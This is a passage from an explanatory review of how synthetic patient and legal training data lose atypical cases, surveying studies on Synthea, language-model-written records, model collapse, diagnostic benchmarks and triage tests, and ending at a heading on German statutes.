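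Synthea's *Releases*, its list of changes, includes work on two of the problem areas. Version 2.7.0 updated the hypertension module, and version 3.1.0 reorganised the metabolic syndrome module, which Chen and colleagues had linked to the blood pressure measure. Version 2.7.0 also added a separate module for sepsis, one of the eight complications of joint replacement, but that module does not necessarily produce cases after surgery. Up to version 3.2.0, the notes list no specific change to joint replacement complications or to deaths from COPD.

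Release notes cannot show whether the rates are now realistic, so somebody would have to run the same measures on a new population. The question still matters to users because Brown University's *Synthea Modules Used in the Generation of SyntheticRI 2026*, which documents a synthetic dataset for Rhode Island, includes the modules for hypertension, COPD and total joint replacement.

### A generator fitted to real records loses less

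Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, tested MDClone, a commercial system of this kind that works from a hospital's own records. They repeated five clinical studies from an Israeli hospital on synthetic versions of the same patients. The results were close to the real ones when there were many patients relative to the number of variables.

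The synthetic data were less accurate for small groups. One of the studies measured how often patients on blood thinners also received a drug to protect the stomach. For two small groups of patients, the proportion in individual synthetic datasets differed from the real proportion by as much as 10.5 percentage points, although the average over 1,000 datasets was within two points.

MDClone also removes values that could identify a patient because few others share them. This protects privacy, but an unusual combination of features makes a patient atypical as well as identifiable. A generator may therefore have to leave out some atypical patients even when its source data includes them.

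### Language models write textbook patients

A language model doesn't follow a flowchart, so it could in principle produce a complication that no programmer thought of. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined what two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, wrote when asked for British mental health records. They combined two ages, two genders and several options for ethnicity, sexuality, diagnosis, medication, risks and past treatment into 12,960 patient stories. Each model wrote an assessment, a letter, a referral and a care plan for every story.

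The prompts gave a diagnosis but hardly any symptoms, so the models generated most of the symptoms themselves. In one published example, a 25-year-old woman with bipolar disorder has pressured speech, racing thoughts, grandiosity, severe insomnia, extra energy and impulsive behaviour, which is most of the standard symptom list for mania. One example can't establish how often this happened, but this case is what a model would produce if it worked from the list.

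One of the team, a professor of mental health nursing, reviewed a sample of 192 documents. The patients were mostly realistic, with plausible combinations of symptoms and treatments, but the details were often unrealistic. Referral letters between professionals explained what a common antidepressant is, as a textbook would. Some records gave a patient's treatment only as "antipsychotics", without naming a drug, or cited unspecified laboratory tests as the basis for a diagnosis. Suggested doses tended to be near or above the top of the recommended range. Sharoff and colleagues think the models had probably not been trained on real records and were imitating research papers, teaching materials and court reports.

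The models also filled gaps with stereotypes. Llama's documents mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients whose stories were otherwise identical. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories, so the rate per story was about 24 times as high. For Mistral, it was about 1.5 times as high.

The review is limited because its only clinical reviewer was an author, the models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and there were no real records for comparison. The result on drug references is the firmest because it comes from a count over the whole collection and needs no outside standard.

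### Forty consultations, forty women

Larger models can write far more convincing cases and still produce a narrow range of patients. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) asked four leading models of the time to simulate consultations for ten kinds of plastic surgery. They named the operation in the prompt and asked for a detailed demographic profile, but let the model choose the details.

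All 40 patients were women. None was under 25 or over 65, and ten were called Maria. High blood pressure and diabetes were the most common other conditions, with eight patients each.

Some of this imbalance is realistic, since three of the ten operations were on the breast. The other seven included hand surgery, eyelid surgery and nose reshaping, which many men have. If 85% of real patients for those seven operations were women, the chance that 28 patients drawn independently would all be women would be about 1%.

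Three clinically trained raters nevertheless gave the transcripts average scores of 4.5 or more out of 5 on every criterion, including realism. These scores are compatible with the missing men because a rater who reads one consultation with a 45-year-old woman called Maria has no reason to object to it. The problem is visible only when someone counts the patients in the whole set, so a developer who checks cases one at a time can approve all of them and still have a badly skewed collection.

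### Few patients have more than one disease

*Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which a language model plays a patient for students to interview. Most of the systems gave each patient one disease. The review places ten studies in a category called "rare/multiple disease types", but mostly because their systems covered many diseases across different patients, rather than several in one patient. Only one of the ten simulated rare diseases.

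Li and Lutfi found few attempts to simulate patients with several illnesses, and most of the datasets the systems rely on also centre on one main disease.

They report a similar weakness with vague or atypical complaints, such as chronic fatigue or low mood, which the systems portrayed inconsistently. A main complaint of tiredness gives the model little information, because tiredness appears in many textbook entries and distinguishes few of them.

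These systems are designed to teach students, not to train models, and beginners may well learn better from one disease at a time. In addition, a single supervised researcher screened the studies. The review is therefore good evidence of what developers usually build, but weaker evidence of what a language model could produce if asked for combined cases. Some generators, such as *SynGP500*, are designed to be more realistic.

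### Rewriting a real note also loses detail

A model that rewrites a real note starts with the whole case and need not invent anything, so any loss must come from the rewriting. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes.

The researchers broke a small sample of notes into separate factual claims and used another model to check which claims the rewritten notes kept. The rewritten notes were mostly accurate but incomplete. About 90% of the claims in Llama's versions were supported by the original notes, but Llama kept only 59% of the original claims, and only 31% in notes of more than 2,000 words. Mistral kept 81% overall and 72% in long notes.

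The rewritten notes usually kept the main picture of the patient. Models that predicted death in hospital or readmission worked about as well with rewritten notes as with originals. Diagnosis coding, which requires choosing among about 8,000 codes, became 4% to 10% less accurate on a combined measure of missed and wrong codes. The rewritten notes also tended to leave out medical devices and precise locations in the body, and to add more general terms. So although rewording keeps atypical patients in the dataset, as noted earlier, it may remove the details that made them atypical.

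Splitting long notes into pieces of about 150 words raised the share of claims that Llama kept to 79%. It also led to slightly more unsupported statements, because each piece lacked the context of the others.

Liu and colleagues also found a benefit for rare categories when they trained on both original and rewritten notes and tested on real ones. For 391 codes that appeared only ten times each, the accuracy score nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104, but remained very low. Rewording can evidently make better use of a few real examples, though it still requires those examples.

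### What disappears over repeated rounds

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of what goes missing, and in what order. It examines what would happen if hospitals filled their records with AI-written text and developers trained new models on it. The study began with real records and looked at repeated training, the setting in which model collapse occurs, so it bears only indirectly on data made from reference texts.

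The team first fine-tuned a model on real documents and had it generate a synthetic set. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that set, had it generate the next set, and repeated the process through a fourth synthetic generation. Because they used a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data and not from repeatedly training the same model.

They ran the experiment on several kinds of medical text and images. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and on 790 mixed clinical notes. A larger version of GPT-2 generated discharge instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a more recent model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing. A system built on Llama 2 generated reports from X-ray images, and an image generator produced X-rays.

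In the mixed clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell in every generation:

| | Different medical terms | Different words of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 18,970 |
| First synthetic generation | 464 | 18,258 |
| Second | 379 | 10,988 |
| Third | 303 | 7,494 |
| Fourth | 222 | 5,850 |

The first generation is the most relevant to a developer who generates data only once. It lost 29% of the medical terms but only 4% of the total vocabulary, so counting all distinct words would not have revealed most of the loss. Part of that first drop may have occurred because the synthetic text was shorter. The published ratio of distinct words to total words implies that the first synthetic set was only about 58% as long as the real one, and a shorter text contains fewer terms. The later sets were slightly longer than the first, so length cannot explain the further fall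 from 464 terms to 222.

By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of X-ray reports that He and colleagues examined, and most of the remaining findings were pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. The model's settings probably contributed, because it chose each token from the 50 most likely at a reduced temperature.

The system that wrote reports from images was given the same 9,781 real X-rays in every round, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. The share of its reports that were unique still fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for an X-ray that showed a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper's figures for one of these abnormalities, a collapsed lung, contradict each other. Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, but in another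 the model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The overall decline does not depend on that condition, since detection of four others fell below 10%.

Two physicians corrected 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation of model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations.

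The people in the generated X-ray images also became more alike. The share of men rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered in middle age.

### The glaucoma notes, where vocabulary grew

In the glaucoma records, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, a large improvement by the usual measures of variety.

The new words were mostly irrelevant to medicine. Terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent, and the names of procedures became 62.9% less frequent. By the last generation, the records had largely lost the distinctions between types that doctors need to choose a treatment. Karouzos and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in general-purpose models. To check whether atypical patients are present, a developer has to count clinical features, because a count of words can rise while those features disappear.

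The experiments as a whole exaggerate what is likely to happen in hospitals. He and colleagues describe their set-up as controlled and accelerated, and hospitals do not delete their old notes each time a model writes new ones. When Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite its own notes five times, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell gradually. They never retrained the model, and each new version had an earlier note to work from. Most of the models that He and colleagues used were also small or old, and larger ones may lose rare findings more slowly.

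### Three attempts to stop the loss

He and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing in real data, generating more synthetic data, and filtering. For text, they trained GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports per round, except when testing larger volumes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The first model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Different words in the reports after four rounds | Perplexity on real reports |
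|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 62 | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 84 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 43 | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 93 | 8.1 |

More synthetic data did not help. He et al. conclude that it made the decline worse, but the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. In the image experiment, the generated patients were 74% male with larger volumes of synthetic data and 70% male without them.

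Training on 25% real data almost restored the model's ability to predict real reports. Larger shares improved its score slightly further, to 6.8 with 50% real data and 6.2 with 75%. But with 25% real data, the reports it wrote used only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data. A model can therefore predict real text well and still generate cases with little variety, so a developer who wants to use it as a generator needs to check its output separately.

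The filter kept the three-quarters of synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured the half of the real reports furthest from the average. This more than doubled the vocabulary, to 93 words, and in the image experiment it improved picture quality by 40% over the same mixture without a filter. He and colleagues conclude that filtering combined with real data preserves diversity. That conclusion is too generous for text, because the vocabulary had started in the thousands and 93 words cannot describe many kinds of patient.

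They suggest at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real. A developer who has that many real records has much less reason to generate synthetic ones. A developer who starts from a reference text and has no real records can't use the filter either, because both its parts measure distance from real reports.

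## Do medical models trained on such cases fail on atypical patients?

A model trained on data that lacks atypical cases may still recognise some atypical patients, either because of its earlier training or because those patients resemble typical ones. He and colleagues counted false reassurances after repeated rounds of training, so their results don't establish what happens when a developer generates data only once.

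A decisive study would train one model on generated cases and another on the same number of real ones, test both on real patients, and report results separately for typical and atypical patients. Among the available studies, those that train on generated cases don't report results for atypical patients separately, and those that compare typical with atypical cases use models whose training data is largely undisclosed.

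### Generated scans tested on real patients

The most direct tests come from medical imaging. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator, to make X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs from written prompts. They trained classifiers on these images alone and tested them on real ones. For pneumonia and kidney stones, they also trained a classifier on an equal number of real images. For retinal detachment, they compared their classifier with VisionFM, an existing model for eye images.

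The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Disease and test images | Trained on generated images | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first set of X-rays | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, second set of X-rays | 0.792 | 0.845 |
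| Kidney stones, CT scans | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public photographs | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private photographs | 0.663 | 0.628 |

This is a success for generated data. None of the differences on the public datasets was statistically significant. But the classifiers trained on real images scored higher in all three like-for-like comparisons, and the kidney stone estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

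The fall from 0.963 to 0.663 on the private photographs seems consistent with a model that had learned only the textbook presentation. Peng and colleagues also warn that a general-purpose generator may have been trained on public test images, which would inflate the public result. But VisionFM, which did not rely on Nano Banana's images, fell by about as much, from 0.937 to 0.628. The private photographs may have shown subtler disease, come from different cameras or had less reliable labels. Separate results for typical and atypical detachments would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison pools all the patients.

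AUROC also measures only how well a classifier ranks patients. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs a realistic probability as well. The classifiers trained on generated images gave more realistic probabilities than their counterparts for pneumonia and kidney stones, but in other tests they tended to overestimate the risk.

Generated images were also useful as a supplement. Peng and colleagues' dataset of real neck artery ultrasound scans included few people at either end of the age range. Adding generated scans for those ages raised the AUROC for recognising people aged 60 or over from 0.790 to 0.814, and for those aged 44 or under from 0.748 to 0.777. This is good evidence that a generator can supplement the data for a group with few real examples. It is weaker evidence about atypical cases, since a 40-year-old with an ordinary scan is uncommon in that dataset but typical of 40-year-olds.

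### Rare-disease systems trained on simulated patients

SHEPHERD, a system that ranks the genes that could explain a patient's rare disease, learns from simulated patients. Its developers add noise to the simulated cases so that they don't simply repeat the database entry for each disease. If adding noise worked badly, SHEPHERD should do worse on real patients than on simulated ones.

*Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), which proposes a rival to SHEPHERD, reports that SHEPHERD ranked the correct gene first for 13.0% of simulated patients and 17.1% of real patients from MyGene2, a site where families and doctors share genetic cases. These results show no drop in accuracy on real patients, although both figures are low.

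The comparison is rough. It includes only the MyGene2 patients whose gene was in the rival system's network. The published percentages fit 14 correct answers among 82 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 27%. The full set of 146 patients also has only 48 different causal genes, so many of the patients pose much the same problem.

*Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* gives an idea of how realistic simulated patients can be. Its pipeline generated 20 patients for each of 2,134 genetic disorders, or 42,680 in all. On average, each had 18 features of disease, 13 or 14 features listed as absent and 14 candidate genes. The paper compares some of them with 121 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whom other doctors have been unable to diagnose, partly because many present atypically. The real patients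 averaged 24.1 features and 13.1 candidate genes, and simulated patients with the same diseases averaged 21.6 and 13.9.

Those averages are close, so a simulator doesn't have to give every patient the full textbook list. But it may still leave out the wrong features. A simulator that drops features at random can match the average number, whereas in real patients, which features are missing often depends on age, treatment or a second disease, as it did in the Dutch meningitis patients on immunosuppressive drugs.

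### Near-perfect scores on DDXPlus

Researchers widely use DDXPlus, a much larger collection of simulated patients, to train and compare diagnostic models. It contains over 1.3 million patients, simulated from a medical knowledge base, and covers 49 diseases. According to *H-DDx* (2025), an average patient has about ten symptoms and three items of medical history.

In *DDxT*, Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) trained a model on DDXPlus to list possible diagnoses. Its average accuracy was 99.82%, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong diagnoses, was 0.947 out of 1. Both figures come from tests on other patients from the same dataset.

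Language models do well on these patients even without specialised training. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), which introduced the DiagGym simulator, models from several companies diagnosed between 81% and 95% of DDXPlus patients correctly. This suggests that most of the simulated patients fit descriptions the models already knew, although having only 49 possible diseases also makes the task easier.

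*DDXPlus* (2022) warns against using any model trained on its dataset in practice before rigorous evaluation, including a check that the model covers the population it will serve. It does not present the dataset as a substitute for real patients. A score of 99.82% on test cases from the same source as the training data does not show that the model covers that population.

### Text models that are tested on more generated text

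The survey by Apartsin and Aperstein includes 13 new projects that generate clinical messages, conversations and reports. Almost all of them test their models on data from the same source as the training data. According to the survey, strong evidence from models trained entirely on synthetic communication and tested on real communication is still largely missing.

Testing a model on synthetic messages can be circular, as one of the projects shows. GPT-4o-mini generated about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean section, with the severity of each case fixed in the prompt. A classifier trained on these messages sorted new ones into four levels of severity with an F1 score of about 0.97. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 without any training on the task, but it was classifying messages it had generated. Its score mainly measures whether it associates the same words with the same severity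 when it writes and when it reads. A real patient who plays down heavy bleeding might use different words.

Another project changed only how patients expressed themselves. The team started with 1,200 clean descriptions of 24 diseases and had a language model add repetition, digressions and personal stories while keeping the diagnosis. The accuracy of BERT, a standard text classifier, fell from 98.3% on the clean descriptions to 79.2% on the noisiest ones. FLAN-T5's accuracy fell less, from 97.1% to 87.1%. Real patients may also differ from the generated ones in their symptoms, which this test doesn't cover.

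The clearest exception is a study that tested classifiers on real questions about medicines. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 questions from an online forum as critical or general, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra critical questions because the real ones were scarce. With the extra questions, GPT-4.1's F1 score as a classifier of real questions rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Two smaller medical models reached 0.90. The training set still included real questions, so the result supports using generated text to supplement a rare category but doesn't show that it can replace real text altogether.

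### What a missing real-patient test leaves unknown

In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2026) trained models entirely on synthetic accounts. They had Google's Gemini write first-person accounts to fit chosen scores on three questionnaires: 351 for the PHQ-9 (depression), 375 for the LSAS (social anxiety) and 251 for the PCL-5 (post-traumatic stress). They then trained simple models to predict the score from the text. The best models explained 92% of the variation in depression scores, 95% in social anxiety scores and 85% in post-traumatic stress scores.

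The study includes no real patient's words, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson state that its results do not imply the models would work on real text. They recommend the method for building prototypes.

The task was easy because a model can learn the depression scale from tone alone. In the published examples, the account for a score of 1 begins "I'm feeling pretty good overall", while the one for a score of 19 describes exhaustion, withdrawal from other people and dark thoughts. A real person with a score of 19 might write mostly about back pain, or insist that everything is fine.

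People with the same score can also have very different symptoms. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, so a total of 14 can come from 30,276 sets of answers. Some describe a person who cannot sleep or eat but rarely feels hopeless, while others describe someone who often feels hopeless but sleeps and eats normally. The 351 generated accounts cover all the totals from 0 to 27 and can include only a tiny fraction of these combinations. The published figures don't show whether the models would predict real scores almost as well as generated ones or be useless.

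### Typical and atypical anatomy

Other researchers test existing models on both typical and atypical cases. These tests can show that a model does worse on atypical cases, but not why. Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model knows how much of its training data came from reference texts, generated cases or real patients. A model trained only on real patients might also do worse, because real data contains few examples of a rare variant and an atypical case may give any diagnostician less evidence to work with.

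*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap. It pairs rare anatomical variants with typical examples in a set of 200 medical images, and tests 22 models on basic questions, such as how many fingers a hand has. Average accuracy was 74% on typical anatomy and 29% on atypical anatomy. GPT-5, the best model on atypical images, scored 43% on them and 80% on typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images, at 90%, but only 25% on atypical ones.

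Depending on the model, between 65% and 95% of errors matched typical anatomy. The models reported two separate kidneys in 95% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one, and counted five fingers in 80% of cases where the hand had extra fingers. A model that always gave the usual answer, regardless of the image, would get every typical image right and every atypical one wrong, so some of the 74% may also be guesswork.

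Several obvious fixes had little effect. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on typical images, but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones. Giving models more time to reason made no consistent difference. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual improved results by 5 to 13 percentage points for most of the models that Mayer and colleagues tried it on, but made one worse. When they allowed "unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the atypical images.

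This is strong evidence that the models of 2025 relied on what bodies usually look like, even when the image contradicted it. Newer models may have improved. Counting fingers is also very different from diagnosing a disease, and Mayer and colleagues note that they did not test whether patients with atypical anatomy get worse diagnoses.

### Rare diseases in real hospital notes

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, tested diagnosis itself. They searched the notes of 1,000 hospital patients for mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. The final set contains 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. A program then extracted each patient's recorded findings, about 128 on average. Five open models each used these findings to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

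The best of the five models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, included the right disease in its ten guesses 40.1% of the time and put it first 20.3% of the time. Some patients had more than one rare disease, and counting by patient lowered the top-ten figure to 35.2%. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for medicine did worse, at 26.3% by disease.

The same Llama 3.3 model diagnosed 87.5% of the simulated DDXPlus patients. The two tasks are too different to attribute the gap to simulated versus real patients. DDXPlus has 49 diseases, most of them fairly common, while diagnosing the hospital patients means choosing among thousands of rare ones.

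In the hospital test, patients whose disease a model named had many more findings in common with the disease's entry in Orphanet, the rare-disease database, than patients whose disease it missed. A model that had learned diseases from their descriptions would show this pattern, but so would a perfect diagnostician, because a patient with fewer of the known features provides less evidence for the disease. To separate the two explanations, expert doctors would have to diagnose the same patients from the same lists of findings. If the doctors did much better than the models on patients who shared few findings with the Orphanet entry, that would suggest the models were failing to use evidence in the lists.

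Many of the 128 findings probably had nothing to do with the rare disease, since most hospital patients have several problems. The models therefore had to handle combined cases as well as atypical ones, without being told which findings belonged together.

The scoring method can greatly affect the results of such tests. Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, ran a small model on 500 published reports of patients with uncommon presentations. The exact name of the disease was among the model's first five guesses in 6.6% of cases. When a program also accepted guesses with a similar meaning, the figure was 75.2%. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and matching by meaning may accept related but wrong diseases, so the real figure is somewhere between the two. Singh had no comparison group of typical patients.

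### Textbook emergencies and less obvious ones

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises members of the public on how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms.

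The clear emergencies among these cases were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of 64 responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The team then tested it on a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, a torn aorta and bacterial meningitis, all with classic symptoms, such as a headache, fever and stiff neck for meningitis. ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses.

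The 52% depends mostly on one patient, so its difference from 0% isn't clear evidence of failure on less typical emergencies. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. All five came from versions with laboratory results, and ChatGPT Health gave the right advice every time the ketoacidosis patient described only symptoms.

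The asthma case resembles an atypical one. Difficulty finishing a sentence is a classic sign of a severe attack, but this patient could still speak normally. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's normal speech as reassuring, even in versions where the test results showed that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have had too few cases at the extremes of urgency, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

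Their prompt also required the answer as a single letter and discouraged questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of each case through six other models to find out how much this mattered. The rate of underestimated emergencies changed with the format:

| How the case was put and answered | Emergencies underestimated |
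|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

All the underestimates with the original prompt concerned the asthma patient without test results, so this case is difficult for other models too. But in every free answer counted as an underestimate, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". In many of these answers, it also told the patient to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. In an earlier experiment with a different description of an asthma attack, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in every attempt when they could answer freely.

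The official answers are also open to dispute. A doctor reviewed 15 of the hardest responses from the whole set of cases and agreed with the official range of acceptable advice for only six. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or repeat the four classic emergencies, so they neither confirm nor refute the original contrast. It remains plausible that these assistants handle textbook emergencies better than less obvious ones, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often they fail.

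Two tests of later models don't settle the question either, because they group patients by urgency, and an urgent case may be typical or atypical. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models gave the right advice 89% of the time and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care.

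### Very hard cases that AI gets right

The best evidence against a general weakness on unusual patients comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

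The system therefore did as well on the very hard cases as on the more ordinary ones, while the physicians did worse. This means the system could recognise more than textbook patients.

But some journal cases are hard because few doctors have seen the disease, not because the patient is atypical. A model that recalls textbooks well has a large advantage on those cases. The system could also order tests, which can identify a disease that the symptoms don't reveal. For example, a blood test can reveal a heart attack in a patient with no chest pain, if someone thinks to order it. Like the commercial models above, the system also draws on an undisclosed mixture of training data, so its success does not show that generated cases would have been enough.

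### How hindsight makes test cases easier

Test cases from published reports and hospital records give a model another advantage it wouldn't have with a newly arrived patient, because the person who wrote them up already knew the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this could help. Using records of emergency admissions, they gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diseases.

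| Description of the patient | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary written in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diseases from the descriptions did not change the gap. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut), still pointed to the answer. Someone who knows the diagnosis tends to select the details that fit it, which makes the patient look more typical than they did on arrival.

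Missing notes explain part of the gap. The hospital database lacks the notes that doctors made when they first interviewed the patients, and a doctor might have learned about the black stools by asking. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the difference of about 14 percentage points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They found a smaller gap, of 11 points, in a second group of patients from the same database.

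They also examined simulated test results. In many interactive benchmarks, a language model acts as a gatekeeper that answers the system's requests for information and invents results for tests that nobody performed. One such gatekeeper, when given the full record and the diagnosis, often made atypical patients look typical. When a patient's real result was normal but the disease usually causes an abnormal one, it simulated an abnormal result 61% of the time. When given only the patient's sex and main complaint, it did so 39% of the time.

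Simulated test results could make a diagnostic system look better than it is. In 175 cases where blood tests usually establish the diagnosis, one system included the right disease in its first five guesses 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. A weaker system, which made little use of test results, showed no difference.

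In 2025, Microsoft's researchers tested MAI-DxO and a group of physicians on SDBench, a benchmark whose gatekeeper knew the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues did not test that gatekeeper, and its effect would probably be smaller, because it invents results only for tests that the published case doesn't mention. MAI-DxO and the physicians both got their information from the gatekeeper, so if the *Science* study kept this arrangement, neither had help that the other lacked. When Zhu and colleagues gave six diagnostic systems the easier summaries, all improved, by 7 points on average, and their ranking hardly changed. MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is therefore probably real. The 83% is less likely to hold for patients who have just arrived, because no one has yet worked out which of their complaints matter.

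### Symptom checkers and the cases nobody tests

Symptom checkers, the websites and apps that advise people about their symptoms, have a longer record of public testing than chatbots. The first systematic study, in 2015, used 45 written cases from sources that included medical textbooks, and most later studies copied its method. Kopka and Feufel (2026) note in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that these cases tend to be idealised and unambiguous, and that current evaluations "do not specifically include atypical presentations". Published accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how well symptom checkers perform on typical patients.

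Kopka and Feufel propose improving the tests by taking cases from real patients in realistic proportions. Such tests should include some atypical patients, though Kopka and Feufel expect doctors to have trouble agreeing on the right advice for them.

One step of their procedure could remove these patients again. It discards any case on which the better symptom checkers do no better than the worse ones, on the grounds that such a case does not help to measure overall ability. It also allows evaluators to drop cases that every checker gets wrong, unless physicians can solve them. These rules are standard for exam questions, and they assume that a single ability underlies all the answers. The anatomy test shows that this assumption can fail. Of the 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images and Gemma 3 4B scored lowest, but on atypical images Gemma scored 37% and Gemini 25%.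 If symptom checkers behave the same way, the first rule would discard atypical cases because the leading checkers fail on them.

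## How well do models trained on cases generated from statutes handle real legal disputes?

A legal dispute may have no settled answer until a court gives one, whereas a blood test can confirm even an unusual heart attack. Developers nevertheless generate legal training data in much the same way as medical data. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), general-purpose models wrote most of the data that developers use to fine-tune legal models, and several teams gave those models statutes to keep the data accurate.

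### What makes a dispute atypical

The standard example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the rule clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle, a toy car or a tank used as a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that, in Hart's account, earlier court decisions help to settle the doubtful cases. Those decisions are not in the statute.

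A generator given only a rule that bans vehicles from a park can easily write a case about a motorist who drives across the grass. If it writes about an ambulance, it must decide whether the ban applies, which the text leaves unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that language models tend to present one reading of a contested term as fact. If the generator did this with the ambulance, its reading would become the case's label in the training data.

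Legislators also leave some terms open on purpose, such as "reasonable" or "fair", so that courts can judge each case on its circumstances. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that better document searches can't settle how to apply these terms, because no reference text defines what is reasonable in every context.

A dispute can be atypical even if every word of the law is clear. Several provisions may apply at once, as when a 16-year-old buys a defective moped. An exception may reverse the result, as when someone injures an attacker in self-defence. The parties may also disagree about what happened. A statute sets out the consequences of certain facts but can't establish whether they occurred, and a generated case usually states the facts as true.

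Real clients also leave out details. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 16 undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important. The other eight wrote almost as much but included only 68.1%. People know their own disputes better than these students knew the cases, but they may have reasons to leave out awkward details.

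### Questions generated from German statutes

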